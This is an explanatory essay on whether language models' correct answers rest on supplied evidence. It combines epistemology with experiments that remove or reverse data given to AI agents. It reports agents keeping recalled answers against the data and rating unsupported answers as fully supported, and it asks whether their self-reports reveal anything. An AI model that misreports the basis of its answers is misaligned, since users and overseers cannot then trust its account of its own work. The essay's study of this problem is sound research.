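# Can language models tell which of their correct answers rested on evidence?

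## Lucky guesses, supported answers and answers that rest on evidence

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. People use them (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known) to read documents, analyse data and answer questions about both. Sometimes a model's correct answer does not come from the material it was given, although a reader who finds the answer correct will usually assume that it does. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of depression interviews, describes a model that has to judge from a transcript whether a patient has a sleep problem. The model answers that there is no sleep disturbance, which agrees with the patient's clinical score, even though nobody mentioned sleep in the interview.

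Xu and colleagues make no claim about how the model reached its answer. It may have learned that most people in such interviews score zero on that item, treated silence as a denial, or just picked one of two labels. Anyone who relies on the answer would want to know whether the model can report afterwards which of these happened, and whether that report is reliable.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

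The first question is how likely the answer is to be right. If nine in ten of the patients interviewed sleep normally, "no sleep disturbance" has a 90% chance of being right for a patient picked at random, and we can work that out without reading the transcript.

An answer is supported if the information available to the model is enough to justify it, however the model reached it. That information comes from the prompt and from stored knowledge. The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the question, any instructions, and any documents or data that come with them, which researchers call the context. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

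*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable test that looks only at the context, which is sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A context that places him in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it also mentions that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient. The test does not require the context to be true, so a document with a wrong date can fully support a wrong answer.

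Xu and colleagues apply stricter rules to their interviews. A patient who says that her mother can't sleep has given no evidence about herself, and insomnia in college falls outside the period the questionnaire covers. "I haven't been sleeping well this week" counts as evidence. Showing that a symptom is absent takes more, because the patient's statements have to cover every relevant part of it. A patient who denies any trouble sleeping and one who was never asked can both get a clinical score of zero, but only the denial supports the model's answer.

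That leaves the question of whether the information produced the answer. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses it to separate the good reasons that a person merely has from those on which the belief rests. In the standard puzzle case, a superstitious lawyer consults cards and concludes that his client, who is accused of eight murders, is innocent of the eighth. He then finds in the evidence a complicated argument for the same conclusion. He sees that the argument is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to make him believe the conclusion. Keith Lehrer, who devised the case, thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was not convinced, because a belief that rests solely on the cards did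 not seem to him to be justified, let alone knowledge. Whoever is right, a language model can be in a similar position when its prompt contains a document that settles the question but it would have given the same answer without the document.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, make this testable. They study AI agents, which are models that write and run code to analyse scientific data, and ask what the agent would have answered if the data had been different. An evidence-grounded answer, in this sense, is one the model would change or withdraw if someone reversed or removed the supplied evidence.

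Any definition of this kind excludes some answers that the evidence may have helped produce. A model may both read a fact in a document and remember it from training. If the document is removed, the model still gives the same answer, though reading may have played some part in it. Excluding such an answer seems right for anyone who wants to learn something from the evidence, because an answer that would have been the same whatever the document contained gives no information about the document.

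### Where a correct answer can come from

Readers tend to assume that a model got its correct answer from supplied evidence, by finding the sentence in the transcript or running the right calculation on the dataset. Researchers can look for signs of where an answer came from in two places. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The other is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. Activations change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. Neither the chain of thought nor the activations are a plain record of an answer's origin, and Zhang and Li caution that written reasoning need not reflect what drove the answer.

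A second origin is recall from training, which is not suspect. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but cannot remember how they learned it. They seem justified anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports more than one view of why. One is that the belief still rests on the forgotten source. Another is that the person needs a reason now, and has one because feeling certain about such things has proved reliable in the past.

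This second account applies fairly directly to language models. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct. If it is well calibrated on facts of a certain sort, its confidence is some reason to accept the next such fact it recalls. In *Defining Knowledge*, which compares philosophers' definitions with the way AI researchers use the word, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) list calibrated confidence among the things that might justify a model's belief, along with a chain of thought, a citation, and a method that traces the answer to particular training texts. They regard it as unsettled which of these are valid. If any of them is, a recalled answer can be a supported answer even though it did not rest on the document in the prompt.

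A model can also reach a correct answer by elimination. Zhang and Li asked an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a dataset from human tendon. They had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the files. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other kinds of cell, so a model that has learned this can choose PECAM1 without any measurements of it. This reasoning justifies choosing PECAM1 from the four options, but the answer isn't based on anything the agent found in the tendon data. It is also hard to tell elimination from recall here. When Zhang and Li swapped PECAM1's values with those of a rival gene, so that the data pointed to the rival, Opus still answered PECAM1, which looks more like recall than elimination.

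Base rates narrow the field in another way, and philosophers disagree about whether they justify an answer. In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Smith imagines a computer that picks one of a million numbers at random and shows a red background for one of them and a blue background for the rest. The owner switches it on and goes into the next room without looking at the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing of the set-up, wanders in and sees a blue screen. The owner's belief that the screen is blue is more likely to be true than Bruce's, since eyesight and lighting mislead people more often than once in a million times. Smith nevertheless holds that Bruce is justified in believing that the screen is blue, while the owner is justified in believing only that this is overwhelmingly likely. If Bruce were wrong, there would have to be some explanation, such as a coloured lamp, whereas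 the owner could be wrong just because the red number came up, with nothing more to explain. Smith says a broad range of epistemologists take for granted the rival view that justification is simply high probability, which would make the owner's belief better justified than Bruce's.

In the sleep case, a model could satisfy both camps by answering that most people in this group sleep normally, but that it can't tell from the interview whether this patient does. The unqualified answer "no sleep disturbance" is acceptable only on the high-probability view, and only while the base rate holds. Xu and colleagues point out that if the pattern changes in another population, the model's past accuracy is no assurance that it will be right about the new patients.

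Finally, a model can be right by chance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their theory predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it is asked for. Occasionally an invented date will be correct, and it will look exactly like a remembered one.

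A lucky guess is a correct answer that neither the supplied evidence nor the model's stored knowledge justified. Fierro and colleagues cite two philosophers' reasons for not calling it knowledge. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not even a belief, because beliefs cohere with other beliefs, and Robert Nozick holds that a guess lacks justification.

Several of these origins occur together in ordinary use. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient to answer the question. The examples they looked at included yes-or-no questions with even odds, questions with only a couple of possible answers, and questions about facts the models had already learned in training.

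### How many correct answers are guesses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. For 40 of them, the prompt contains enough evidence to determine the answer, and the model gets 38 right. For the other 60, it has no evidence in the prompt or in its stored knowledge, so it guesses at random and gets 30 right. Lucky guesses therefore make up 30 of its 68 correct answers, or 44%.

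For the general case, write *u* for the share of questions on which the model has to guess, *g* for the chance that a guess is right, and *a* for the model's accuracy on the rest. Then:

share of guesses among correct answers = *u*·*g* / (*u*·*g* + (1 − *u*)·*a*)

With the numbers above, this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38). Tutoring software applies the same arithmetic to pupils' answers. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates from a pupil's answers whether the pupil has mastered a skill. It uses a guess rate and a slip rate, which is the chance that a pupil who has the skill gets the item wrong. With a 40% prior chance of mastery, a slip rate of 5% and a guess rate of 50%, one correct answer raises the chance of mastery to 0.38/0.68, or 56%. The other 44% is the chance that the pupil guessed.

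The share of lucky guesses depends heavily on the kind of question. It falls to 28% with four options instead of two, and to less than half a percent for birthdays, where a guess has one chance in 365 of being right. Lucky guesses are therefore mostly a problem for yes-or-no questions and those with a short list of options. The share also falls, to about 6%, if the evidence settles 90 of the 100 two-option questions.

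Nobody can tell from the total score what share of a model's correct answers are lucky. A model that is right on all of 36 informed questions and guesses on 64 others with even odds also scores 68, and 47% of its correct answers are lucky. A model with weak evidence on every question could score 68 with no pure guesses. Pradhan and colleagues note the same problem with pupils, since different guess and slip rates can fit the same answers equally well.

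The usual marking scheme doesn't discourage guessing either. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that answered "I don't know" to the 60 open questions would score 38, thirty points less than the one that flipped coins.

If the only change is that the same option is right for 90% of the 60 questions without evidence, and the model has learned this, it gets 54 of them right by always choosing that option.

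| | Questions | Correct, even odds | Correct, one option right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence settles the question | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| No evidence on the case | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 92 |
| Share of correct answers without evidence | | 44% | 59% |

The score has gone up, and so has the share of correct answers that did not rest on the evidence. Whether the 54 answers count as lucky guesses depends on the dispute over base rates, since the model's stored knowledge justifies high confidence in them, but they are certainly not evidence-grounded. A calibrated model will now report a confidence of 0.90 on them, only slightly below the 0.95 it reports on the informed answers. With coin flips, the two confidences were 0.50 and 0.95.

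Researchers measure how well a score separates two groups with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the coin-flip version, every informed answer scores higher than every guess, so the AUROC is 1.

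In the 90% version, even slight rounding of the confidence score makes it harder to tell which correct answers rested on evidence. Suppose the model states its confidence in tenths. It reports 1.0 on 20 of the informed questions and gets them all right, and it reports 0.9 on the other 20 and gets 18 right. It also reports 0.9 on the 60 questions without evidence and gets 54 right. Its calibration is perfect, yet only 18 of the 72 correct answers with a confidence of 0.9 came from the evidence. The AUROC for telling the informed correct answers from the other correct answers is 0.76, because confidence measures how likely an answer is to be right, whether or not it rests on evidence.

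## What can be known about an answer after it is given

### Supported answers that are right by luck

A supported answer can be right by luck, just as a guess can. On the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true by luck. In his first case, a man has applied for a job and has strong evidence that a rival will get it. He has also counted ten coins in the rival's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact he will get the job himself and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket, so his belief is true even though he based it on evidence about his rival.

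Philosophers call this epistemic luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Matthias Steup, who thinks it uncontroversial that such luck is incompatible with knowledge. A language model's answer could be lucky in the same way. Suppose a clinic attaches another person's transcript to a patient's file. The person in the transcript denies any trouble sleeping, the model answers "no sleep disturbance", and the patient happens to sleep well too. The answer is supported, and it may also be evidence-grounded, if the model would have answered differently had the transcript described insomnia. But it is still right by luck, because the transcript is about someone else.

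Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports something similar from experiments in which a language model suggested ways to make programs run faster. For one program, the model recommended vectorization, which lets a processor handle several numbers in one step, and predicted fewer cache misses, the delays that occur when data are not in the processor's fast memory. The program did run faster, but not because of fewer cache misses. Overall, the model's changes worked about 72% of the time, while its explanations matched the measurements 41% of the time.

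A mistaken explanation can still lead to a correct recommendation. An engineer with a mistaken theory about cache misses may recommend vectorization because of that theory, and it may work for another reason. So Chacón Sartori's conclusion that the model's actions were not based on its explanations doesn't follow. To find out whether the explanation led to the recommendation, someone would have to change the explanation and see whether the recommendation changed.

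### Sensitivity and safety

The two standard repairs to the traditional analysis both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity, the condition that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The job applicant fails this test because, with nine coins in his own pocket, he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten. Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa have each defended versions of the other repair, safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong, meaning that the belief stays true in similar situations. The applicant also fails this test, since he could easily have had one coin fewer.

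The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists several advantages of safety, one of which concerns scepticism. A brain in a vat, fed false experiences, would still believe that it was not a brain in a vat. Sensitivity therefore implies that nobody knows they are not one, even if they know that they have hands, an odd result that safety avoids.

Safety has another advantage that matters more for language models, which is that it applies to truths that could not have been otherwise. Sensitivity depends on what a model would have answered if the truth had been different, so it is no use for 17 × 23, which is always 391. But the model could easily have made a mistake in the multiplication, and safety takes that into account. A rough test of safety is to ask the same question many times, perhaps in different words, and check whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3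 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so it would have failed this test even if one of them had been right. Answers that state firmly learned facts, such as PECAM1 being a marker of endothelial cells, often pass without depending on the supplied evidence.

An evidence-reversal test measures sensitivity by changing the data rather than the facts they describe. Zhang and Li take this approach because nobody can change which genes are active in human tendon to see whether a model's answer changes too. They use a fixed statistic to compute *s*\*(*E*), the answer that the data *E* support. For the tendon question, it is the gene whose average activity in endothelial cells most exceeds its average in all other cells. An evidence-grounded answer has to respond when someone removes or reverses the evidence, and stay the same under edits that don't affect *s*\*, such as shuffling the order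 of the cells.

Reversing the evidence is a version of the sensitivity test that checks whether an answer would change had the data supported something else, rather than had the answer been false. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. In the case of the wrong transcript, the model's answer is sensitive to the transcript but not to how the patient sleeps. An answer can also fail the reversal test for a good reason. Zhang and Li allow that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology. Someone who knows endothelial cells well could keep the answer PECAM1 because they think the data were probably mislabelled. That answer may be right about the cells, but the scientist did not get it from the data.

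### Why a single run cannot settle the matter

These conditions concern what the agent would have done on edited data, which the record of a single run doesn't show. Zhang and Li state this as a proposition. Let τ be the transcript of a run on the data *E*, consisting of the code the agent ran and the results it saw, and let *a* be its final answer. For any τ and *a*, there are two possible agents that produce exactly this transcript and answer on *E* but respond differently to some edit of *E*. Someone who sees only τ, *a* and the answer key therefore cannot determine whether the answer is evidence-grounded.

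The proof constructs the two agents so that both produce τ and *a* on the original data. When the evidence is reversed, the first agent switches to the option that the data now support, and the second keeps its old answer. This is possible because an agent's behaviour on one dataset does not constrain its behaviour on another. An evaluator who looks only at the original run receives identical material for both agents and has to give both the same verdict. Only the first agent's answer is evidence-grounded, so the verdict is wrong about one of them.

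The proof covers any written reasoning in the transcript, since both agents can write the same words. It is so general that it's easy to read too much into it. A similar argument shows that one correct sum can't prove that a calculator adds, because another device could print the same sum and get the next one wrong. The proposition rules out certainty, but a transcript can still change the probability that an answer is evidence-grounded. Suppose half of an agent's correct answers are evidence-grounded, and the transcript contains a relevant calculation for 90% of those and 45% of the others. A correct answer with such a calculation then has a two in three chance of being evidence-grounded. To estimate the 90% and the 45%, someone has to edit the evidence in a sample of cases and see which answers change.

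### Whether the limit applies to the model itself

The two agents in the proof must differ in their weights or in the software around them. For any prompt, a model's weights and settings fix the probability of each possible answer. So there is a fact about how the model would have responded to reversed data, and anyone who can run the model can find it out by testing. By assumption, the evaluator in the proposition can't do this.

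It is less clear what the model itself can know. When a user asks whether it would have given the same answer had the data pointed the other way, the model has not run that case. It has the conversation so far, the activations it computes from that conversation, and the same weights that would have produced the other answer. These don't guarantee that it can predict what it would have said, just as a person may wrongly predict how she would react to bad news even though her brain presumably determines that reaction. But the proof doesn't rule out self-knowledge either, because the two agents could give different but true replies to the user's question. Only experiments can show whether actual models can answer that question correctly.

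Reading the model's reply doesn't settle the question, because the same construction works with the reply included in the transcript. Two possible agents could produce the same analysis, the same answer and the same assurance that they would have followed the data, when only one of them would have. Even if a model can tell what its answer rested on, a reader needs a track record to find that out, drawn from cases where someone has checked the model's self-reports against edited evidence.

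### What people can say about their own judgements

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can report what influenced their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) held that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce those judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

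Another of their studies more closely resembles a model responding to a prompt. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide", and on average such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports were a poor guide to the pairs' actual effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number probably affected.

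People also credited things that had made no difference. Students read an extract from a John Updike novel, and 86% of those whose version included a passage about a baby's messy crib said the passage had increased the extract's emotional impact. Students whose version left out the passage rated the impact the same. A model does the equivalent when it cites a document that played no part in its answer.

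These mistakes alone don't show how people arrive at their explanations, so Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with observers' guesses. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure each fact's actual effect on the ratings. The participants then said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence someone.

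| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were right about what had shaped their judgement of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated with the true effects at 0.98. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both were applying common beliefs about what affects people's opinions. They proposed that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. By this standard, a model's report that it used a document is not a sign of awareness when the document plainly contains the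 answer, since any reader would have guessed the same.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people might do better if told in advance to watch their own thinking. In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that no result could refute the thesis as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. They reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table are also fragile, because each one compares averages for only five facts.

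Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that comparing participants with observers confounds the test. An accurate introspector and an accurate theorist will agree because both are right, so the match between participants and observers on intelligence doesn't show whether the participants were introspecting or theorising. This seems correct, but it doesn't apply to the other three judgements, where the participants' reports were inaccurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the decision process itself. Even if that is a good defence of introspection, it doesn't help with a model's answers, because whether an answer rested on a document is a question about causes.

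For a long time there was little new evidence. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, described the 1977 article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but knew of no experimental programme that continued it. The best evidence against the 1977 article comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed in nine respects, and then reported how much weight they had given to each respect. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The average prediction of 147 decision scientists for homes was 0.44.

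Morris and colleagues also included observers, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The participants still did better than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for evidence of this advantage and had not found it.

Both results may be right. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked about features that anyone would consider, such as the size of a home. Nisbett and Wilson asked without warning about influences that hardly anyone would consider. People may be able to report what they considered and still miss the effect of a stocking's position on the table. A base rate that a model learned in training could be like either kind of influence, one the model can report or one it misses.

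*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on introspection training, points out that if training makes people's reports more accurate, researchers still have to show that people have not just become better at theorising about themselves. The same would apply to a model trained to report its sources.

### Judging an answer when the outcome is known

Anyone who asks what a correct answer rested on already knows that it was correct, and this can distort their judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how far people could have anticipated an outcome once it is known. The usual advice is to judge a prediction only by the information available when someone made it. Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that the outcome is relevant too.

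His example is a fan who studies the evidence and expects a basketball star to stay in Cleveland. The star moves to Miami. The fan could say that the evidence was misleading, that the outcome was not part of it, and that it would be unfair to criticise him for something he could not have known. Bronfman nevertheless thinks that the move is some evidence that the fan misjudged what he had read. His argument has three premises:

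1. It is rational to be more confident that an event will happen on the assumption that the evidence favours it than on the assumption that it doesn't.
2. In general, if a hypothesis makes an event more likely, then learning that the event happened is evidence for the hypothesis.
3. There is no special reason to exempt hypotheses about what the evidence favours.

Only the first premise needs defending. Bronfman compares ideal reasoning to an expert lawyer who has read the same documents as you. If you learned that she was confident a ruling was lawful, you would become more confident of it too, and ideal reasoning deserves at least as much deference. An opponent might reply that good reasoning weighs only the evidence about the ruling and ignores evidence about how well anyone reasons. Bronfman answers with the example of a drug that nearly always makes people reason absurdly about flowers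 without noticing. People who learn they have taken it should lose confidence in their conclusions about flowers, even if their reasoning was faultless this time.

The argument seems sound, but the effect can be very small. Take again the 100 two-option questions, where the evidence settles 40 and the model gets 38 of those right. Before anyone marks the answers, a question picked at random has a 40% chance of being one of the 40. If the model flips coins on the rest, a correct answer raises that chance to 38/68, or 56%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 2/32, or 6%. If instead the model always chooses the same option on the rest, and that option is right 90% of the time, a correct answer raises the chance only to 38/92, or 41%. Treating a correct answer as a sign of good evidence in this second case would be hindsight bias.

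Bronfman assumes that people know exactly what their evidence was. This assumption is unusually easy to meet for a model's prompt, because a transcript can preserve the prompt word for word. It is much harder to meet for stored knowledge, because nobody has a list of what a model has learned. His argument also covers only what the evidence supported, and a person can make a prediction that agrees with excellent evidence without having used that evidence.

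### When a self-report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They think the whole account most likely imitates what human writers say about their work. Some of it might be true, such as the claim to have chosen a simple rhyme scheme, but that would not make it introspection if the model would have written much the same regardless of what happened inside it.

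Their second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each word choice. The model can't read this setting directly. With a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro described its replies as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. They offer it as an illustration, not a measurement of ability, and a model that always answered "low" would also have been right in this case. With a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report.

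The temperature report would not pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, because an outside reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text. A report can therefore meet the causal requirement without privileged access. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know where an answer came from, because a report that depends on the true source is useful even if an observer could have produced it.

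A model's report of its source is of no use if it doesn't depend on the true source, however often it is accurate. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 correct answers rested on the supplied document, and the model names the document as its source for all 100. Seventy of these reports are accurate. But the model would have named the document whatever the true source was, so none of the 70 accurate reports meets the causal requirement, and a reader can't use the reports to tell which answers rested on the document.

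## Experiments and audits that count correct answers without evidence

Zhang and Li ran the same agents on the same questions repeatedly while changing the data, which gives a standard for scoring self-reports. Other researchers have audited finished answers, checking whether the supplied text supports an answer or whether the written reasoning is sound. These audits take less work because nobody has to rerun the model.

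### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li took most of their questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice test based on the findings of 41 published biology studies. Each question comes with data files from a study, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. Of the 193 questions, 22 can be answered by computing a single statistic from the files. The files did not support the official answer to four of those, which left 18. Some of the 18 ask which gene marks a type of cell, and others ask which type of cell is most common in a tissue.

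For each question they prepared three edited versions of the files, one with only harmless changes, one without the evidence, and one in which the evidence points to a different option. For questions about genes, they mostly deleted or swapped genes, as with PECAM1. For the others, they removed some cells. They chose the statistic for each question in advance and recomputed it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove clues to the editing, because during development one agent detected a swap from a file name in a compressed file's header.

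The agents ran on three Claude models and two GPT models, three times per version and without access to the web. Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, ran once per version on Claude Sonnet 5. An answer counts as evidence-grounded if it meets three conditions:

1. On the original data, the agent gives the correct answer.
2. With the evidence removed, it gives a different answer or says that the data do not support one.
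3. With the evidence reversed, it switches to the option that the data now support.

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet all three.

| Agent | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | Evidence-grounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
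| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | not run | 67 | 39 |

On average, the three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. More than half of their correct answers therefore failed the test. Chance variation between runs explains little of this. The answer stayed the same 98% of the time after a harmless edit, and also 98% of the time when the agent ran again on the original files.

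Zhang and Li also sorted the correct answers by how the agent responded to the edits. They call an answer derived if the agent reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. An answer is eliminated if the agent kept it after the removal but followed the reversal, and recalled if the agent kept it both times. On the question about endothelial cells in tendon, all sixteen runs chose PECAM1 with the original data. Three of those answers were derived, two eliminated and eleven recalled. Over all 18 questions, fewer than half of the correct answers were derived, roughly a fifth were eliminated and roughly a fifth were recalled. In the rest, the agent reacted to the removal but kept its answer after the reversal, or chose a third option.

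The labels describe behaviour, and Zhang and Li say that they did not observe recall or elimination directly. Some agents may have distrusted the edited data, but in most of the runs where an agent kept the old answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in cell-type proportions, only slightly more often than reversals in general (67% against 61%).

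The figure of 41% depends a good deal on the definition. An agent that follows a reversal has clearly used the data, even if it could also reach the original answer by elimination. If following the reversal were the only requirement, the Claude models would score 61%. If an agent also had to say that the data were insufficient once the evidence was removed, every agent would score between 17 and 28%. Part of Haiku's lead in the table comes from runs in which it changed its answer without saying that the data were insufficient.

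To find out why agents ignored the data, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the files and the text of ten questions. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. Their accuracy with data barely changed, from 94% to 91%, so the models were able to do the analysis. With the names replaced, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

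This is good evidence that familiar names had interfered with agents' use of the data, though the codes also hide other clues in the names. But on the questions with ordinary names, agents followed the reversal in 62% of runs where they had also answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If prior knowledge were the whole explanation, the first figure should be lower. The experiment with codes is the better test because it changes what the agent can recall while keeping the question the same.

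Even 69% may be too low. When the coded gene was missing from the files, agents checked the other three options in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. This inference from the data is sound, but an agent that keeps its answer this way without saying that the data can't determine the answer fails the second condition.

An answer can also depend entirely on the evidence and still be wrong. Zhang and Li gave the agents four artificial genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, where there was little to recall. In one, Opus had to estimate the difference between two groups. The true value was 2.40, and Opus answered 1.87. After Zhang and Li swapped the groups, the true value was −2.40 and Opus answered −1.87. Its answer changed sign with the data, but was outside the permitted margin both times.

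### What the agents reported about their data

With each answer, the agents rated whether the data supported it. After a reversal, the Claude agents that followed the data claimed full support in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for those that kept the old answer. Treated as a yes or no, the rating separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.86. Agents had followed the data in 67% of all runs in these two groups, and in 93% of the runs where they claimed full support.

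Some agents also stated where their answer came from. Zhang and Li edited the data to move the activity of the gene RHO from rods to cones, another type of light-sensitive cell in the eye. Sonnet noticed that the data pointed to cones, suspected a labelling error, and wrote that it chose rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". After a similar swap, Opus kept the gene HES1 and said it had done so by ruling out the other options, "not because the data show it". These statements agree with the results of the edits, but they are selected examples, and Zhang and Li did not count how often agents made such statements.

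The reports were less informative when the evidence was missing. Only 35% of the Claude runs reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and 84% of those gave the original answer anyway. Another 16% still reported full support, and the remaining half or so must mostly have rated the support as partial. Average confidence fell from 90 on the original data to 69.

Agents could consistently say that the data couldn't decide and still give the original answer, because they had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never on intact data. With the evidence missing, their score for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. So the forced choice had hidden some of what the agents could have reported. Agents chose the extra option in only 6% of runs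 with reversed evidence, which is unsurprising because reversed data do support an answer.

These results do not show whether an agent can tell, on ordinary data, that its correct answer was recalled. The original files support the correct answer to all 18 questions, so "fully supported" is the right rating for all 16 PECAM1 answers, including the 11 that would have stayed the same after both edits. The ratings work after a reversal because a recalled answer then disagrees with the data, and an agent can notice this without knowing how it reached the answer.

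A user normally has only the original data. Zhang and Li have the runs needed to check whether lower confidence or a weaker rating on those data predicted that an answer would fail the test, but they don't report this comparison in the paper or its appendices. They also asked for the rating together with the answer rather than afterwards. Asking for both at once could make the rating more accurate, because the model has just done the analysis, or it could change the answer itself.

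An outside reader might have judged the runs as well as the agents did. Zhang and Li had another copy of Opus grade shortened transcripts of the runs, with instructions to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis did not support. Its scores separated runs that followed a reversal from runs that did not with an AUROC of 0.82, close to the 0.86 for the agents' own ratings, although Zhang and Li had told it that the original answer was correct. The comparison is rough, because the transcripts could include the agents' comments and the two figures treat answers that moved to a third option differently. Still, it gives no sign that the agents knew more about the basis for their answers than an outside reader could learn from the transcripts.

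The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few questions. For Opus, the 95% interval for how often it follows a reversal runs from 39% to 80%.

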